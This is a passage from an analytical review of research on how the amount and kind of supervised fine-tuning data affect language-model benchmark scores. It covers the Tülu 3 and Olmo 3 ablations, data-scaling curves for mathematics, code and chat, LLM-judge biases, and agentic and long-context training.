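Three rounds of additions improved the mixture, and two rounds of decontamination then slightly lowered its performance. The team considered a dataset contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any test. They removed every dataset contaminated with questions from the tests reserved for final evaluation. If the overlap was with a test used during development, they removed the whole dataset only if the model did about as well without it, and otherwise deleted just the matching examples. The largest code source, Evol CodeAlpaca, lost 3.5% of its examples because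 of overlap with HumanEval.

They kept existing responses from people or frontier models, and used GPT-4o to write missing responses and replace those from weaker models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions to the new Python problems. Here is the finished mixture, grouped by purpose.

| Purpose | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 36% |
| Code | 142,275 | 15% |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12% |
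| Safety and refusals | 110,983 | 12% |
| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | 11% |
| Multilingual | 100,000 | 11% |
| Precise instruction following | 29,980 | 3% |

### Removing one kind of data at a time

Lambert and colleagues then retrained the 8-billion-parameter model several times, leaving out one part of the mixture in each run. One part was WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. Another was the persona data, a set of problems in mathematics, Python and following precise instructions that GPT-4o wrote to suit imaginary people.

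| Data removed | Average | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 86.2 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| WildChat | 58.9 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 85.3 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Safety data | 58.0 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
| Persona data | 58.6 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 84.5 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Mathematics data | 58.2 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 86.0 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |

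Without the mathematics data, the model scores 12.1 points lower on GSM8K and 8.0 lower on MATH. It scores 19.2 points lower on IFEval without the persona data, and 18.4 lower on the safety tests without the safety data.

These effects are much too big to be luck. Five runs of the complete recipe with different random seeds averaged between 59.8 and 60.1, and every ablation scored at least 0.9 points below that range. Scores on a single test vary more than an average of twelve, perhaps three or four times as much if the errors are independent, but a 12-point drop on GSM8K is still far outside the noise. Differences of about a point are doubtful, particularly since the 60.1 in the top row is the best of the five seeds.

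The HumanEval result is one such doubtful difference. The score fell from 86.2 to 84.5 without the persona data, which include 34,999 Python problems, and Lambert and colleagues count this as evidence that those problems help. But the score also fell to 84.5 without the safety data, even though refusals don't teach Python. The test has 164 problems, so the difference is about three problems. No run in the table removes the larger body of code examples, so the ablations provide much less evidence about code than about mathematics.

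Lambert and colleagues also write that the GSM8K score dropped when they removed the persona data, but their table shows it rising from 76.2 to 76.8. The difference is small enough to be chance. The result is still surprising, because the persona data include nearly 50,000 grade-school word problems written for this skill, and the model did just as well without them.

Removing the mathematics data hurt because the mixture lacked mathematics rather than because it was smaller. Assuming that the team removed the whole category, the run lost about a third of its examples and a third of its updates. If size mattered, other skills should have suffered too, but they mostly didn't. HumanEval changed by 0.2 points and MMLU by 0.1, BBH rose by one, and only IFEval fell by as much as two.

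This is good evidence that a model needs mathematics examples to do well on mathematics tests, which Jha and colleagues had already found with far smaller sets. It doesn't show that the model needs 334,000 of them, because it only compares using all of them with using none. The persona run tests an intermediate amount, since about 220,000 of the persona examples are mathematics problems.

| Mathematics examples left in the mixture | GSM8K | MATH |
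|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.1 | 23.5 |
| 114,312 | 76.8 | 30.1 |
| 334,252 | 76.2 | 31.5 |

On this reading, the first third of the mathematics data accounts for all of the gain on GSM8K and more than four-fifths of the gain on MATH. The other two-thirds add 1.4 points on MATH, close to the 1.1-point change from removing the unrelated safety data. The comparison is an imperfect test of how the amount of data affects scores, because the persona problems differ in kind from the public ones that remained and each row is a single run. Even so, it is hard to conclude from these results that mathematics scores were still improving quickly at 300,000 examples.

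### Larger samples of the same mixture

Lambert and colleagues tested quantity more directly by training on proportional samples of the final mixture. The average score kept rising up to the full mixture, with large improvements on GSM8K, but the TruthfulQA score fell as the sample grew.

This is the best evidence in the Tülu reports for the stronger claim. Every sample contains the same categories in the same ratio, so the larger sets can't have scored higher by covering a skill that the smaller ones lacked entirely. The gains also showed no sign of levelling off. Lambert and colleagues say they stopped at 939,344 examples because they had set other prompts aside for preference training, and they don't claim that more examples wouldn't have helped.

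The public mathematics sets may contain the more valuable examples, which would reconcile this result with the persona run, where GSM8K scores held up without two-thirds of the mathematics data. The persona run left the public sets untouched, while a half-size sample cuts them in half. If this explanation is right, some examples matter much more than others, and a well-chosen subset might do better than a random sample of the same size. Researchers have since used the Tülu pools to test automatic data selection for this reason.

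Another explanation is that the models trained on smaller samples also received fewer updates, so they may have been undertrained. Lambert and colleagues found that training on the Tülu 2 mixture for more than two epochs brought no further improvement, but that mixture has 326,154 examples. A sample of 10,000 might well benefit from many more passes, as LIMA apparently did from 15.

Keeping the proportions fixed also leaves few examples in the smaller categories. A random thousand from the Tülu 3 mixture would contain about 356 mathematics problems and 32 examples of precise instruction following, and the model would have to learn the 25 types of constraint in IFEval from those 32. Poor results from such a sample are weak evidence of what a thousand examples chosen with IFEval in mind could achieve.

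Zhou and colleagues predicted that extra examples would stop helping, but the decline on TruthfulQA suggests that a large mixture can also make some behaviour worse. In this case, preference training later reversed the decline, raising the 8B model's score from 46.8 to 56.1.

### Rival mixtures and stronger teachers

The improvement from Tülu 2 to Tülu 3 appears to support the case for large mixtures. To compare the two mixtures, Lambert and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model on the old one. They also included two models from other open projects in the comparison.

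| SFT mixture, 8B models | Average | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | IFEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAmmoTH2 | 46.4 | 63.7 | 30.5 | 72.8 | 34.9 | 47.8 |
| Tülu 2 | 48.3 | 60.4 | 14.0 | 66.9 | 42.3 | 70.7 |
| RLHFlow SFT V2 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 35.7 | 86.2 | 52.7 | 43.5 |
| Tülu 3 | 60.1 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 86.2 | 72.8 | 93.1 |

Nearly tripling the number of examples coincided with gains of 15.8 points on GSM8K and 19.3 on HumanEval, and the MATH score more than doubled. But almost everything else about the dataset changed too. Many Tülu 2 responses came from DaVinci003 or early versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4, while the new responses in Tülu 3 came largely from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two Alpaca datasets gave some idea of how much a better teacher can help without any extra prompts. The mix of skills also shifted, from perhaps 50,000 examples of worked reasoning to 334,000 devoted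 to mathematics. The comparison shows that Tülu 3 is a much better dataset, but not how much of the improvement is due to its size.

The other two models weaken the claim that larger datasets produce better models. MAmmoTH2, trained on a very large set of questions and answers extracted from the web, has a lower average score than the Tülu 2 model. It came within a point of Tülu 3 on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, but its large dataset didn't bring similar gains in code or instruction following.

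RLHFlow is the stronger rival. It beats Tülu 3 by 5.4 points on GSM8K and 4.2 on MATH, and ties with it on HumanEval. Tülu 3 has the higher overall average only because of its safety score. Without safety, the remaining eleven tests average 57.1 for Tülu 3 and 57.2 for RLHFlow. Even that near-tie depends on Tülu 3's 20-point lead on IFEval, and Tülu 3 was trained on the constraint types in that test. Tülu 3 is still a sensible choice for a team that wants a safe general assistant, but RLHFlow is better for mathematics alone.

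The choice of base model also makes the results harder to interpret, since a Qwen model with extra mathematics pretraining reaches 56.4 on MATH when fine-tuned on the same Tülu 3 mixture.

### Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid

OLMo 2 reused the Tülu 3 recipe. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues more than doubled the size of the mixture and replaced most of its short answers with long reasoning traces. The set for the 7B Think model contains 669,354 code examples, nearly five times as many as Tülu 3, and 956,835 in mathematics and science, which together make up 72% of the mixture. Alibaba's QwQ-32B generated most of the new traces for mathematics, code and precise instructions, and DeepSeek-R1 generated those for chat and safety. Where an existing trace broke off before the answer, the team used QwQ-32B to generate a complete one of up to 32,000 tokens.

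Merrill and colleagues applied the same recipe to Olmo Hybrid as a proof of concept. This model replaces three-quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers with recurrent ones, which carry information forward in a compact running state. Its purpose was to compare architectures with the training data held as constant as possible, so it adds no new evidence about how many examples SFT needs.

Ettinger and colleagues couldn't test every combination at full size because training on two million long traces is expensive. Their base mix was 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, an open collection of mathematics, code and science problems with reasoning traces. Each run either added as many as 100,000 examples from other sources or replaced the base mix's code with other code. All the runs started from an internal OLMo 2 checkpoint, so the scores are well below those of the finished Olmo 3 models. MBPP+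 is another test of short Python programs.

| Training data | Average | MATH | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | MMLU | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 39.2 | 74.6 | 35.4 | 34.7 | 52.4 | 35.7 | 19.0 |
| Base + Aya (multilingual) | 41.9 | 74.0 | 30.5 | 36.0 | 54.4 | 39.6 | 30.2 |
| Base + WildChat and Open Assistant | 44.2 | 74.0 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 58.3 | 48.8 | 38.5 |
| Base + persona instructions | 45.9 | 74.5 | 25.0 | 33.9 | 64.1 | 70.4 | 34.2 |
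| Base + safety | 40.9 | 74.2 | 31.7 | 33.1 | 53.8 | 40.9 | 33.0 |
| Base + SYNTHETIC-2 | 47.3 | 82.0 | 39.6 | 39.7 | 66.5 | 53.4 | 26.9 |
| Code swapped for Nemotron code | 34.5 | 74.4 | 22.6 | 26.2 | 48.6 | 26.6 | 16.6 |
| Code swapped for new Python set | 36.9 | 72.1 | 30.5 | 37.8 | 48.0 | 29.4 | 18.1 |

Every addition raised the average, but only one substantially raised the MATH score. Four of the additions, which supplied chat, safety and formatting examples, roughly doubled the dataset, and MATH stayed between 74.0 and 74.5. Adding SYNTHETIC-2, a set of verified reasoning problems that includes mathematics, raised it to 82.0. The base mix already contained a lot of mathematics, so this is one of the few results to suggest that more examples of a skill help even when the mix already covers it. However, SYNTHETIC-2 may also be a better source, and the experiment can't separate the effect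 of better examples from the effect of more examples.

Most of the additions hurt coding performance. HumanEval+ scores fell in four of the five runs, including a drop of more than ten points when the team added precise instructions. Repeated evaluations of one model vary by only about half a point on this test, so the drops probably reflect real conflicts between skills, though each result comes from a single training run. MBPP+ scores rose in some of the same runs, so I suspect part of the problem is how the models presented their code.

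The MMLU score rose by almost 12 points when the team added examples of precise instruction following, which can't have taught the model much law or biology. More likely, this gain also came from presentation, as the model learned to state its choice in the form the question asked for. Zhou and colleagues predicted this sort of gain, and an ablation table does not distinguish it from new ability.

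Both code swaps lowered the overall average. The Nemotron set lowered eight of the nine scores and raised only GPQA, the noisiest test, by two points. Yet the final mixture included 113,777 Nemotron examples and 466,677 from the new Python set, which had at least raised MBPP+. Ettinger and colleagues justify including each dataset by saying that it helped on at least one evaluation. With nine evaluations, a dataset with no real effect would usually meet that standard by luck. The size of Olmo 3's final mixture is therefore weak evidence that the model needed all of it.

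Olmo 3's Think and Instruct models show that the number of training examples can be a poor guide to benchmark scores. After SFT, the 7B Think model scores 94.4 on MATH and 88.2 on HumanEval+. The Instruct model starts from that checkpoint and trains on another 2.15 million examples, many of them with short, direct responses. Although it has then seen about twice as many examples, its scores fall to 65.1 and 69.8, because the developers taught it to answer without a long reasoning trace. They deliberately traded accuracy for speed, and later training recovered much of the loss.

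Even for the Think model, further imitation eventually lowered scores. Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT of a development version on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B, which averages 83.2 on their tests. The development version's average fell from 70.3 to 64.5, with AIME 2024 dropping from 71.0 to 61.0 and LiveCodeBench from 67.0 to 55.1. They conjecture that the new traces were weaker than the ones the model had already learned from, though a clash between the styles of different teachers could have the same effect. Preference training on the same traces, each paired with a worse response from a tiny Qwen model, raised the average to 72.9.

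## Which skills keep improving as examples are added

The Tülu and Olmo ablations mostly tested whether a mixture needs any data for a given skill. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) varied the amount of data by training the same models on larger and larger samples of mathematics, code or chat data. The effect of adding data differed greatly among the three skills.

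### Mathematics, code and chat

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters for three epochs per run. For mathematics they used GSM8K RFT, which contains about 110,000 solutions to the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. Its creators had a model attempt each problem many times and kept different solutions that reached the right answer. For code they used the 20,022 examples of Code Alpaca, and for chat about 86,000 items from ShareGPT. They trained on each dataset separately, using all of it, then a quarter, and so on down to 1/256.

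The chat scores come from MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's replies in short conversations on a scale of 1 to 10. The GSM8K and HumanEval scores are percentages of problems solved in a single attempt.

| Test | Model | 1/256 | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | *Training examples* | 430 | 1,720 | 6,883 | 27,535 | 110,142 |
| | 7B | 12.7 | 22.7 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 49.1 |
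| | 13B | 18.4 | 27.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 51.4 |
| | 33B | 29.2 | 44.6 | 54.6 | 56.1 | 57.9 |
| HumanEval | *Training examples* | 78 | 312 | 1,251 | 5,005 | 20,022 |
| | 7B | 5.5 | 9.1 | 12.2 | 11.6 | 18.4 |
| | 13B | 10.4 | 12.2 | 12.8 | 13.4 | 18.4 |
| | 33B | 14.0 | 18.6 | 22.0 | 25.6 | 26.8 |
| MT-Bench | *Training examples* | 336 | 1,344 | 5,378 | 21,515 | 86,060 |
| | 7B | 4.00 | 5.11 | 5.61 | 5.85 | 5.88 |
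| | 13B | 2.95 | 5.24 | 5.66 | 6.03 | 6.13 |
| | 33B | 2.30 | 5.99 | 6.17 | 6.66 | 6.63 |

Of these skills, chat comes closest to needing only a small set. Every model improves sharply between 336 and 1,344 examples, and the remaining 84,716 add less than a point. Dong and colleagues read this as support for Zhou and colleagues, who had seen no gain from larger sets. The small later gain may reflect improvement in other skills, since MT-Bench tests mathematics, reasoning and coding as well as writing and role-play. Part of the early jump may only reflect undertraining at 336 examples. Three epochs on so little data give a model few updates, and scores there are very low, with the largest model doing worst.

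Mathematics scores improve with each increase in examples at every model size, but the large gains last longer for the 7B model than for the 33B model. Going from 6,883 examples to 110,142 adds 13.2 points for the 7B model and only 3.3 for the 33B model. The 33B model also does slightly better with 1,720 examples than the 7B model does with 27,535. These results fit well with Ye and colleagues' argument that a stronger starting model needs fewer examples.

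The later gains also seem to come from an unusual kind of extra data: more solutions to the same problems. GSM8K RFT has nearly 15 solutions per problem on average. If they are spread fairly evenly, a random quarter of the set already contains at least one solution to almost every problem, so the rest adds new solutions but hardly any new problems. The 7B model still gained 5.7 points when the training data grew from a quarter of the set to all of it. This is decent evidence that a small model benefits from seeing familiar problems solved in several ways, but it doesn't show what effect 100,000 different problems would have.

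The improvement also carried over only slightly to harder problems. While the 7B model's GSM8K score nearly quadrupled, its score on 500 of the harder MATH problems rose from 2.0 to 4.4, a difference of 12 problems.

The coding results are the hardest of the three to interpret. Dong and colleagues describe the curves at 7B and 13B as irregular. The 13B model gains three points over the first 64-fold increase in data, then five from the last fourfold increase. At 33B, the score rises by three to five points with each quadrupling until the last, which adds only 1.2. Dong and colleagues call this trend roughly log-linear and suggest that Code Alpaca's examples differ too much from HumanEval's problems for the smaller models to connect the two.

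Some of the irregularity may be noise. Each HumanEval problem counts for 0.6 points, so the dip at 7B is a single problem. On MBPP, a larger set of short Python tasks, the same 7B runs score 15.8, 15.8, 16.6, 18.8 and 21.6, which looks much more like steady improvement.

### Mixing the three skills

An assistant needs all three skills, so Dong and colleagues also trained models on the combined datasets, using the same fraction of each. The table shows how many points scores rose or fell compared with training on the relevant dataset alone.

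| Test | Model | 1/256 | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7B | +2.1 | +3.1 | −2.9 | −1.4 | −1.6 |
| GSM8K | 13B | +6.5 | +5.8 | −2.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| GSM8K | 33B | +7.3 | +2.1 | −1.3 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| HumanEval | 7B | +5.9 | +5.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.8 |
| HumanEval | 13B | +1.8 | +5.5 | +1.8 | +0.6 | −1.3 |
| HumanEval | 33B | +3.7 | 0.0 | +4.9 | −3.1 | −7.9 |

When a model has few examples of a skill, examples of other skills help. A model trained on only 78 code examples has barely begun to learn how to answer a request, and another 766 examples of mathematics and chat teach it to do so, even if they contain little code. The extra examples also add training updates. Once the model has plenty of relevant data, it no longer needs this help, and the other examples begin to reduce its performance on the skill.

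Math scores fall only slightly. Each loss is close to what chance could produce in a single run, but scores fell in all nine runs with at least 1/16 of the data, so the effect is probably real. Code scores fall more, especially at 33B, where the full mixture lowers them by almost eight points. Similarly, Olmo 3 reports that most of its additions lowered HumanEval+ scores.

The cause seems to be conflicting examples of the same skill more than the presence of other skills. ShareGPT also contains code and mathematics, in a different style from Code Alpaca and GSM8K RFT. Dong and colleagues used an automatic tagger to find and remove these items, which cut ShareGPT from about 86,000 items to 63,000. With the rest of the data at full size, the 7B model's HumanEval score rose from 14.6 to 17.7 and its GSM8K score from 47.5 to 49.1, close to its scores when trained on each dataset alone.

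Two further experiments by Dong and colleagues separate the amount of a skill's data from its share of the mixture. In the first, they kept all of ShareGPT and varied the amount of mathematics and code. The 7B model's GSM8K score rose from 16.5 to 47.5, much as it had with no chat data. In the second, they kept all the mathematics and code and varied ShareGPT from 336 examples to 86,060. GSM8K stayed between 47.2 and 48.5. The model's score therefore depended on how many mathematics examples it had seen and hardly at all on what else was in the set. This is good support for the basic argument for large mixtures, that each skill needs its own data.

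Keeping a skill takes far fewer examples than building it. When Dong and colleagues trained the 7B model on all the mathematics and code data and then on chat data alone, it scored 32.6 on GSM8K. When they added 430 mathematics and 78 code examples to the chat data, it scored 41.9 with no loss in chat quality. A fresh base model trained on the smallest mathematics sample, also 430 examples, scored only 12.7.

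### What a doubling buys

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the claim that a small number of examples saturates performance. They trained base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or as many as each dataset allowed, always for three epochs. They evaluated the models on mathematics, code, precise instruction following and multi-hop questions, which require the model to find one fact and use it to reach another. One such question asks which government position was held by the woman who played a certain film character, so the model must first identify the actress.

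They found that accuracy *P* follows a power law in the number of examples *D*:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

Here *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each model and task. A larger *b* means a flatter curve. Doubling the data multiplies the score by 2^(1/*b*), whatever the starting point. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, *b* is 7.66, so

$$2^{1/7.66} \approx 1.095$$

and each doubling raises the score by about 9.5% of its current value. With the fitted *a* of 19.47, the formula gives 48.0% at 1,000 examples and 52.5% at 2,000. The second thousand examples therefore buy 4.5 points, and the next 4.5 or so require 2,000 more.

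The table shows the same calculation for the other tasks. The values of *b* come from Raghavendra and colleagues, and the last three columns are calculated from their formula.

| Test for Llama 3 8B | Training data | Largest set | *b* | Relative gain per doubling | Score at 1,000 | Score at largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GSM8K training set | 7,500 | 7.66 | 9.5% | 48.0 | 62.4 |
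| Multi-hop questions | SubQA | 2,700 | 7.77 | 9.3% | 28.1 | 31.9 |
| HumanEval+ | StarCoder Self-Align | 10,000 | 23.43 | 3.0% | 36.4 | 40.2 |
| IFEval | Conifer | 5,000 | 11.90 | 6.0% | 55.5 | 63.5 |
| IFEval | Dolly | 15,000 | 21.12 | 3.3% | 42.9 | 48.8 |

Code improves slowly, with the fitted curves for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B both rising about four points on HumanEval+ between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. The two IFEval rows show how much the kind of data matters. On the fitted curves, a model trained on 1,000 Conifer examples scores nearly seven points higher than one trained on 15,000 from Dolly. Conifer's prompts contain explicit constraints, as IFEval's do, while Dolly's are ordinary requests, such as asking how to start running.

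A power law can describe only part of the curve, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The formula for Llama 3 8B reaches 100% on GSM8K at about 278,000 examples and gives 102.5% for the 334,252 mathematics examples in Tülu 3. The actual score was 76.2, from a closely related base model but with different data and a different prompt. When accuracy is near 100%, the problems still unsolved are probably those where another ordinary example helps least. The formula also fails for a model with no fine-tuning, giving it a score of zero.

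Even for mid-sized datasets, the curve's exact shape is uncertain. Raghavendra and colleagues fitted two constants to four or five non-zero dataset sizes per task, and over so short a range a straight line against the logarithm of *D* would look much the same. On the multi-hop task, which has only 100 test questions, the fitted curve gives 28% at 1,000 examples, but they measured 36%. Their data do support the weaker claim that scores were still rising at the largest size they tried, with each doubling adding a modest amount. They also tested the GSM8K models on GSM1k, a private set of newly written problems of the same kind, and saw a similar trend, so leaked test questions probably don't explain the improvement.

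Raghavendra and colleagues' results conflict with Dong and colleagues' less than they seem to. Both teams built their mathematics data from the same 7,500 problems. Raghavendra and colleagues stopped at 7,500 examples, and all of Dong and colleagues' models were also improving quickly up to roughly that number. The larger LLaMA models slowed down only beyond it.

### Format errors and reasoning errors

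A model's score could rise only because it has become better at presenting its answers. To check, Raghavendra and colleagues collected wrong answers from Llama 3 models before training and after training on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. GPT-4o then labelled each one for errors of format, reasoning and, in mathematics, calculation. To follow the required format, the model had to break the problem into smaller questions, answer each one, print a marker and then state the final answer.

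Format errors fell steeply with the first 100 examples and then levelled off. Reasoning and calculation errors kept falling up to the full training set. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that fine-tuning teaches only style, because the model kept getting better at the problems after it had learned the style.

Raghavendra and colleagues add a much weaker statistical argument. The total number of mistakes by Llama 3 8B correlates with reasoning errors at an *r*² of 0.98 in mathematics and 0.99 on multi-hop questions, compared with 0.93 and 0.83 for format errors. But the comparison covers only four levels of training. Most wrong answers contain a reasoning error almost by definition, so the two counts would almost inevitably move together.

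Raghavendra and colleagues also leave open whether the models learned to reason or learned to use reasoning they already had. They tested every model without worked examples in the prompt, which puts a base model at a disadvantage. Their fitted curve reaches about 62% on GSM8K after 7,500 mathematics examples, while the Tülu 3 run with no mathematics data scored 64.1% with eight worked examples in its prompt. The two runs differ in other ways, including the hundreds of thousands of examples on other subjects used in the Tülu 3 run. Still, with a good enough prompt, the model may already have been able to do some of what fine-tuning added.

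### A thousand chat examples against a thousand mathematics examples

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples each of the task being tested. They had GPT-4o compare the models' responses using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper.

| Test | Correct after LIMA data | Correct after task data | Judge prefers LIMA model | Judge prefers task model | Neither |
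|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| Multi-hop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

On GSM8K, the model trained on mathematics solves three times as many problems as the LIMA model, but the judge almost never prefers it. These judgments are a poor measure of correctness. The LIMA model answered 14.7% of the problems correctly but won 84.4% of the comparisons. If both figures come from the same responses, the judge preferred a wrong answer in at least 69.7% of cases. In many of those, both models were wrong, and choosing the more pleasant answer is excusable. But the mathematics model was right and the LIMA model wrong on at least 31.8% of the problems. Even if every comparison the LIMA model did not win fell within that group, the judge must have preferred a wrong answer to a correct one on about 16% of all problems.

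The likely reason is presentation. GSM8K's solutions are terse chains of small questions and calculations, while LIMA's responses read like help from a patient person. Under the LIMA prompt, the judge picks the more helpful response, and GPT-4o apparently gave manner a lot of weight. Its preference matched the accuracy scores on the multi-hop questions, so a judge isn't always misled, but a judged win rate on a mathematics test doesn't measure mathematical ability.

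Both models were trained on 1,000 examples, so the 31.8-point difference on GSM8K has to come from what the examples contained. This is also evidence against the view that quantity is what counts. A thousand relevant examples were enough for a large improvement, which agrees with what Jha and colleagues had found on other benchmarks. The gap probably overstates the benefit of the task data somewhat, because those examples came from GSM8K's own training set and taught the exact format of its answers.

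### Factual knowledge

The evidence fits the superficial alignment hypothesis best on knowledge. Switching from Tülu 2 to Tülu 3 greatly improved an 8B Llama model's mathematics and code but raised its MMLU score only from 61.8 to 62.1, even though about 105,000 of the Tülu 3 examples were meant for knowledge recall. At 70B, MMLU rose a little more, from 76.0 to 79.4.

When MMLU scores do change, it is often because of the format of the training data, as it probably was when precise instruction examples raised the score in Olmo 3's ablations. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, training on SuperNI also raised LLaMA 13B's score, by more than seven points. Many of SuperNI's tasks require a label or a choice among options, so its examples very likely taught the model how to answer multiple-choice questions. Changing the prompt can have a comparable effect without any training. What appears to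 be the same Tülu 3 checkpoint has published MMLU scores of 62.1 and 65.9.

Scores on other knowledge tests are less flat. Between Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 at 8B, the score rose from 23.3 to 29.3 on PopQA, which asks short factual questions, often about obscure people and things. Dong and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on fractions of WebQuestionsSP, a set of a few thousand factual questions. As the data grew eightfold, the share of questions where the model's top answer was right rose from 49.1% to 64.1%, but 12.3 of those 15 points came from the first doubling. F1, which also penalises missing and superfluous answers, kept climbing from 13.6 to 33.5. A model that was mainly learning which answers to list, and how many, would show this pattern.

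Fine-tuning can put new facts into a model, and Raghavendra and colleagues tested how well the model can then use them. They wrote Facts100, a set of 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's training data ends. Each event has a direct question and a multi-hop question. For example, one direct question is which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and the matching multi-hop question is who that artist's father is.

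The experiment started with two models, the base model and one already trained on multi-hop questions containing no recent news. The model then received the new events either through fine-tuning on the direct questions with their answers or through a prompt containing the relevant event at test time.

| How the model received the event | Base model, direct | Base model, multi-hop | Reasoning-trained model, direct | Reasoning-trained model, multi-hop |
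|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| Fine-tuning | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| In the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

The direct scores after fine-tuning mostly reflect memorisation, since the model had trained on those very questions. On the multi-hop questions, the base model answered only 34 of 100 correctly even with the event in its prompt, while the reasoning-trained model answered 71. Training on old facts had made it much better at using new ones. General chat training helped less. A base model fine-tuned on LIMA answered 48 with the event in its prompt.

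With 100 questions, a difference of about five means little, but most of these differences are far larger. They suggest that adding examples improves a model's ability to apply facts even where it does little to increase the number of facts the model knows, a distinction that is lost when both are called "knowledge".

Adding facts through SFT can also lead models to hallucinate, as Gekhman and colleagues (2024) showed. Raghavendra and colleagues saw the same problem in Facts100, where the base model often recalled the event incorrectly even after training on it. The reasoning-trained model made fewer such mistakes but still made some. It scored 71 on the multi-hop questions with the event in the prompt, compared with 55 after fine-tuning. A larger SFT set is therefore a poor way to add to an assistant's knowledge.

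### Software agents and long documents

The studies so far use short problems. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers the repair of real software. The model works as an agent, reading files, editing code and running tests over many turns before it submits a fix. Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on records of two stronger models doing this work, some as long as 80,000 tokens. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects, in which a fix counts only if it passes the project's tests.

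The share of issues resolved rose from 6.2% with no training to 57.8% with 60,000 samples. Growth was roughly logarithmic at first and flattened after 48,000 samples. The number of turns needed per issue also fell, from 115 to about 94. The gain in issues resolved is far larger than any in the mathematics or code curves, which makes sense because the model had little ability to work this way before training. The gain may be slightly inflated, because the results table lists the 6.2% under a different scaffold (the program that gives the model its tools).

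A bigger problem with the 60,000 figure is that the training set can hardly have contained that many different records. Song and colleagues report 52,845 successful records in total and only 12,567 after filtering. They trained for five epochs, and five passes over 12,567 records make 62,835. If the axis counts a record again on each pass, the flattening began during the fourth pass over the same data. The curve would then be weak evidence of what 48,000 different examples could do, and the model might well have kept improving with fresh ones.

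Wu, Xiao and colleagues provide a cleaner count in *Learning to Learn from Context* (September 2026). They wanted a model to read a long document, such as a technical standard or a game manual, and apply its rules correctly. To stop the model from relying on memory, they changed the names and numbers in 3,515 public documents. They then generated questions and kept only those that their teacher model answered well with the document and badly without it. They drew random subsets of different sizes from the remaining 9,625 examples, with each larger subset containing all of the smaller ones.

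The student model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which was already instruction-tuned. CL-bench has 1,899 such tasks, and an answer counts only if it meets every item on a checklist.

| Training examples | CL-bench score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 |
| 100 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 20.2 |
| 9,625 | 22.8 |

The score rose at every step, including at the intermediate sizes of 300 and 3,000, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the curve shows no saturation. But the gains shrank as the dataset grew. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 added 4.2 points, and the next near-tenfold increase added 2.6. The first thousand examples account for about 70% of the total gain. With another teacher model, GLM-5.2, the curve looks even flatter. A random 3,000 examples gave 19.2 and the full set gave 19.8, a difference well within the noise of a single run.

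The wider tests show the same split between using information and storing it. After training on the full set, the student model gained 14 points on IFBench, a newer test of following precise instructions, and more than 16 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. Its score on LiveCodeBench changed by half a point, and its score on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts, fell from 20.9 to 18.7.

The last table sets these curves side by side. The ranges count training examples as each team reported them.

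| Skill | Model | Range tested | Where gains slowed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 0 to 7,500 | After about 100 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Chat quality | LLaMA 7B to 33B | 336 to 86,060 | After about 1,300 | Dong and colleagues |
| Grade-school mathematics | Llama 3 8B | 100 to 7,500 | Still rising at the end | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Grade-school mathematics | LLaMA 7B | 430 to 110,142 | Gradually after about 7,000, still rising | Dong and colleagues |
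| Grade-school mathematics | LLaMA 33B | 430 to 110,142 | Sharply after about 7,000 | Dong and colleagues |
| Short Python functions | LLaMA 7B and 13B | 78 to 20,022 | No clear point | Dong and colleagues |
| Short Python functions | LLaMA 33B | 78 to 20,022 | After about 5,000 | Dong and colleagues |
| Short Python functions | Llama 3 8B | 100 to 10,000 | Shallow throughout, still rising | Raghavendra and colleagues |
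| Multi-hop questions | Llama 3 8B | 100 to 2,700 | Still rising at the end | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Precise instructions | Llama 3 8B | 100 to 5,000 | Still rising at the end | Raghavendra and colleagues |
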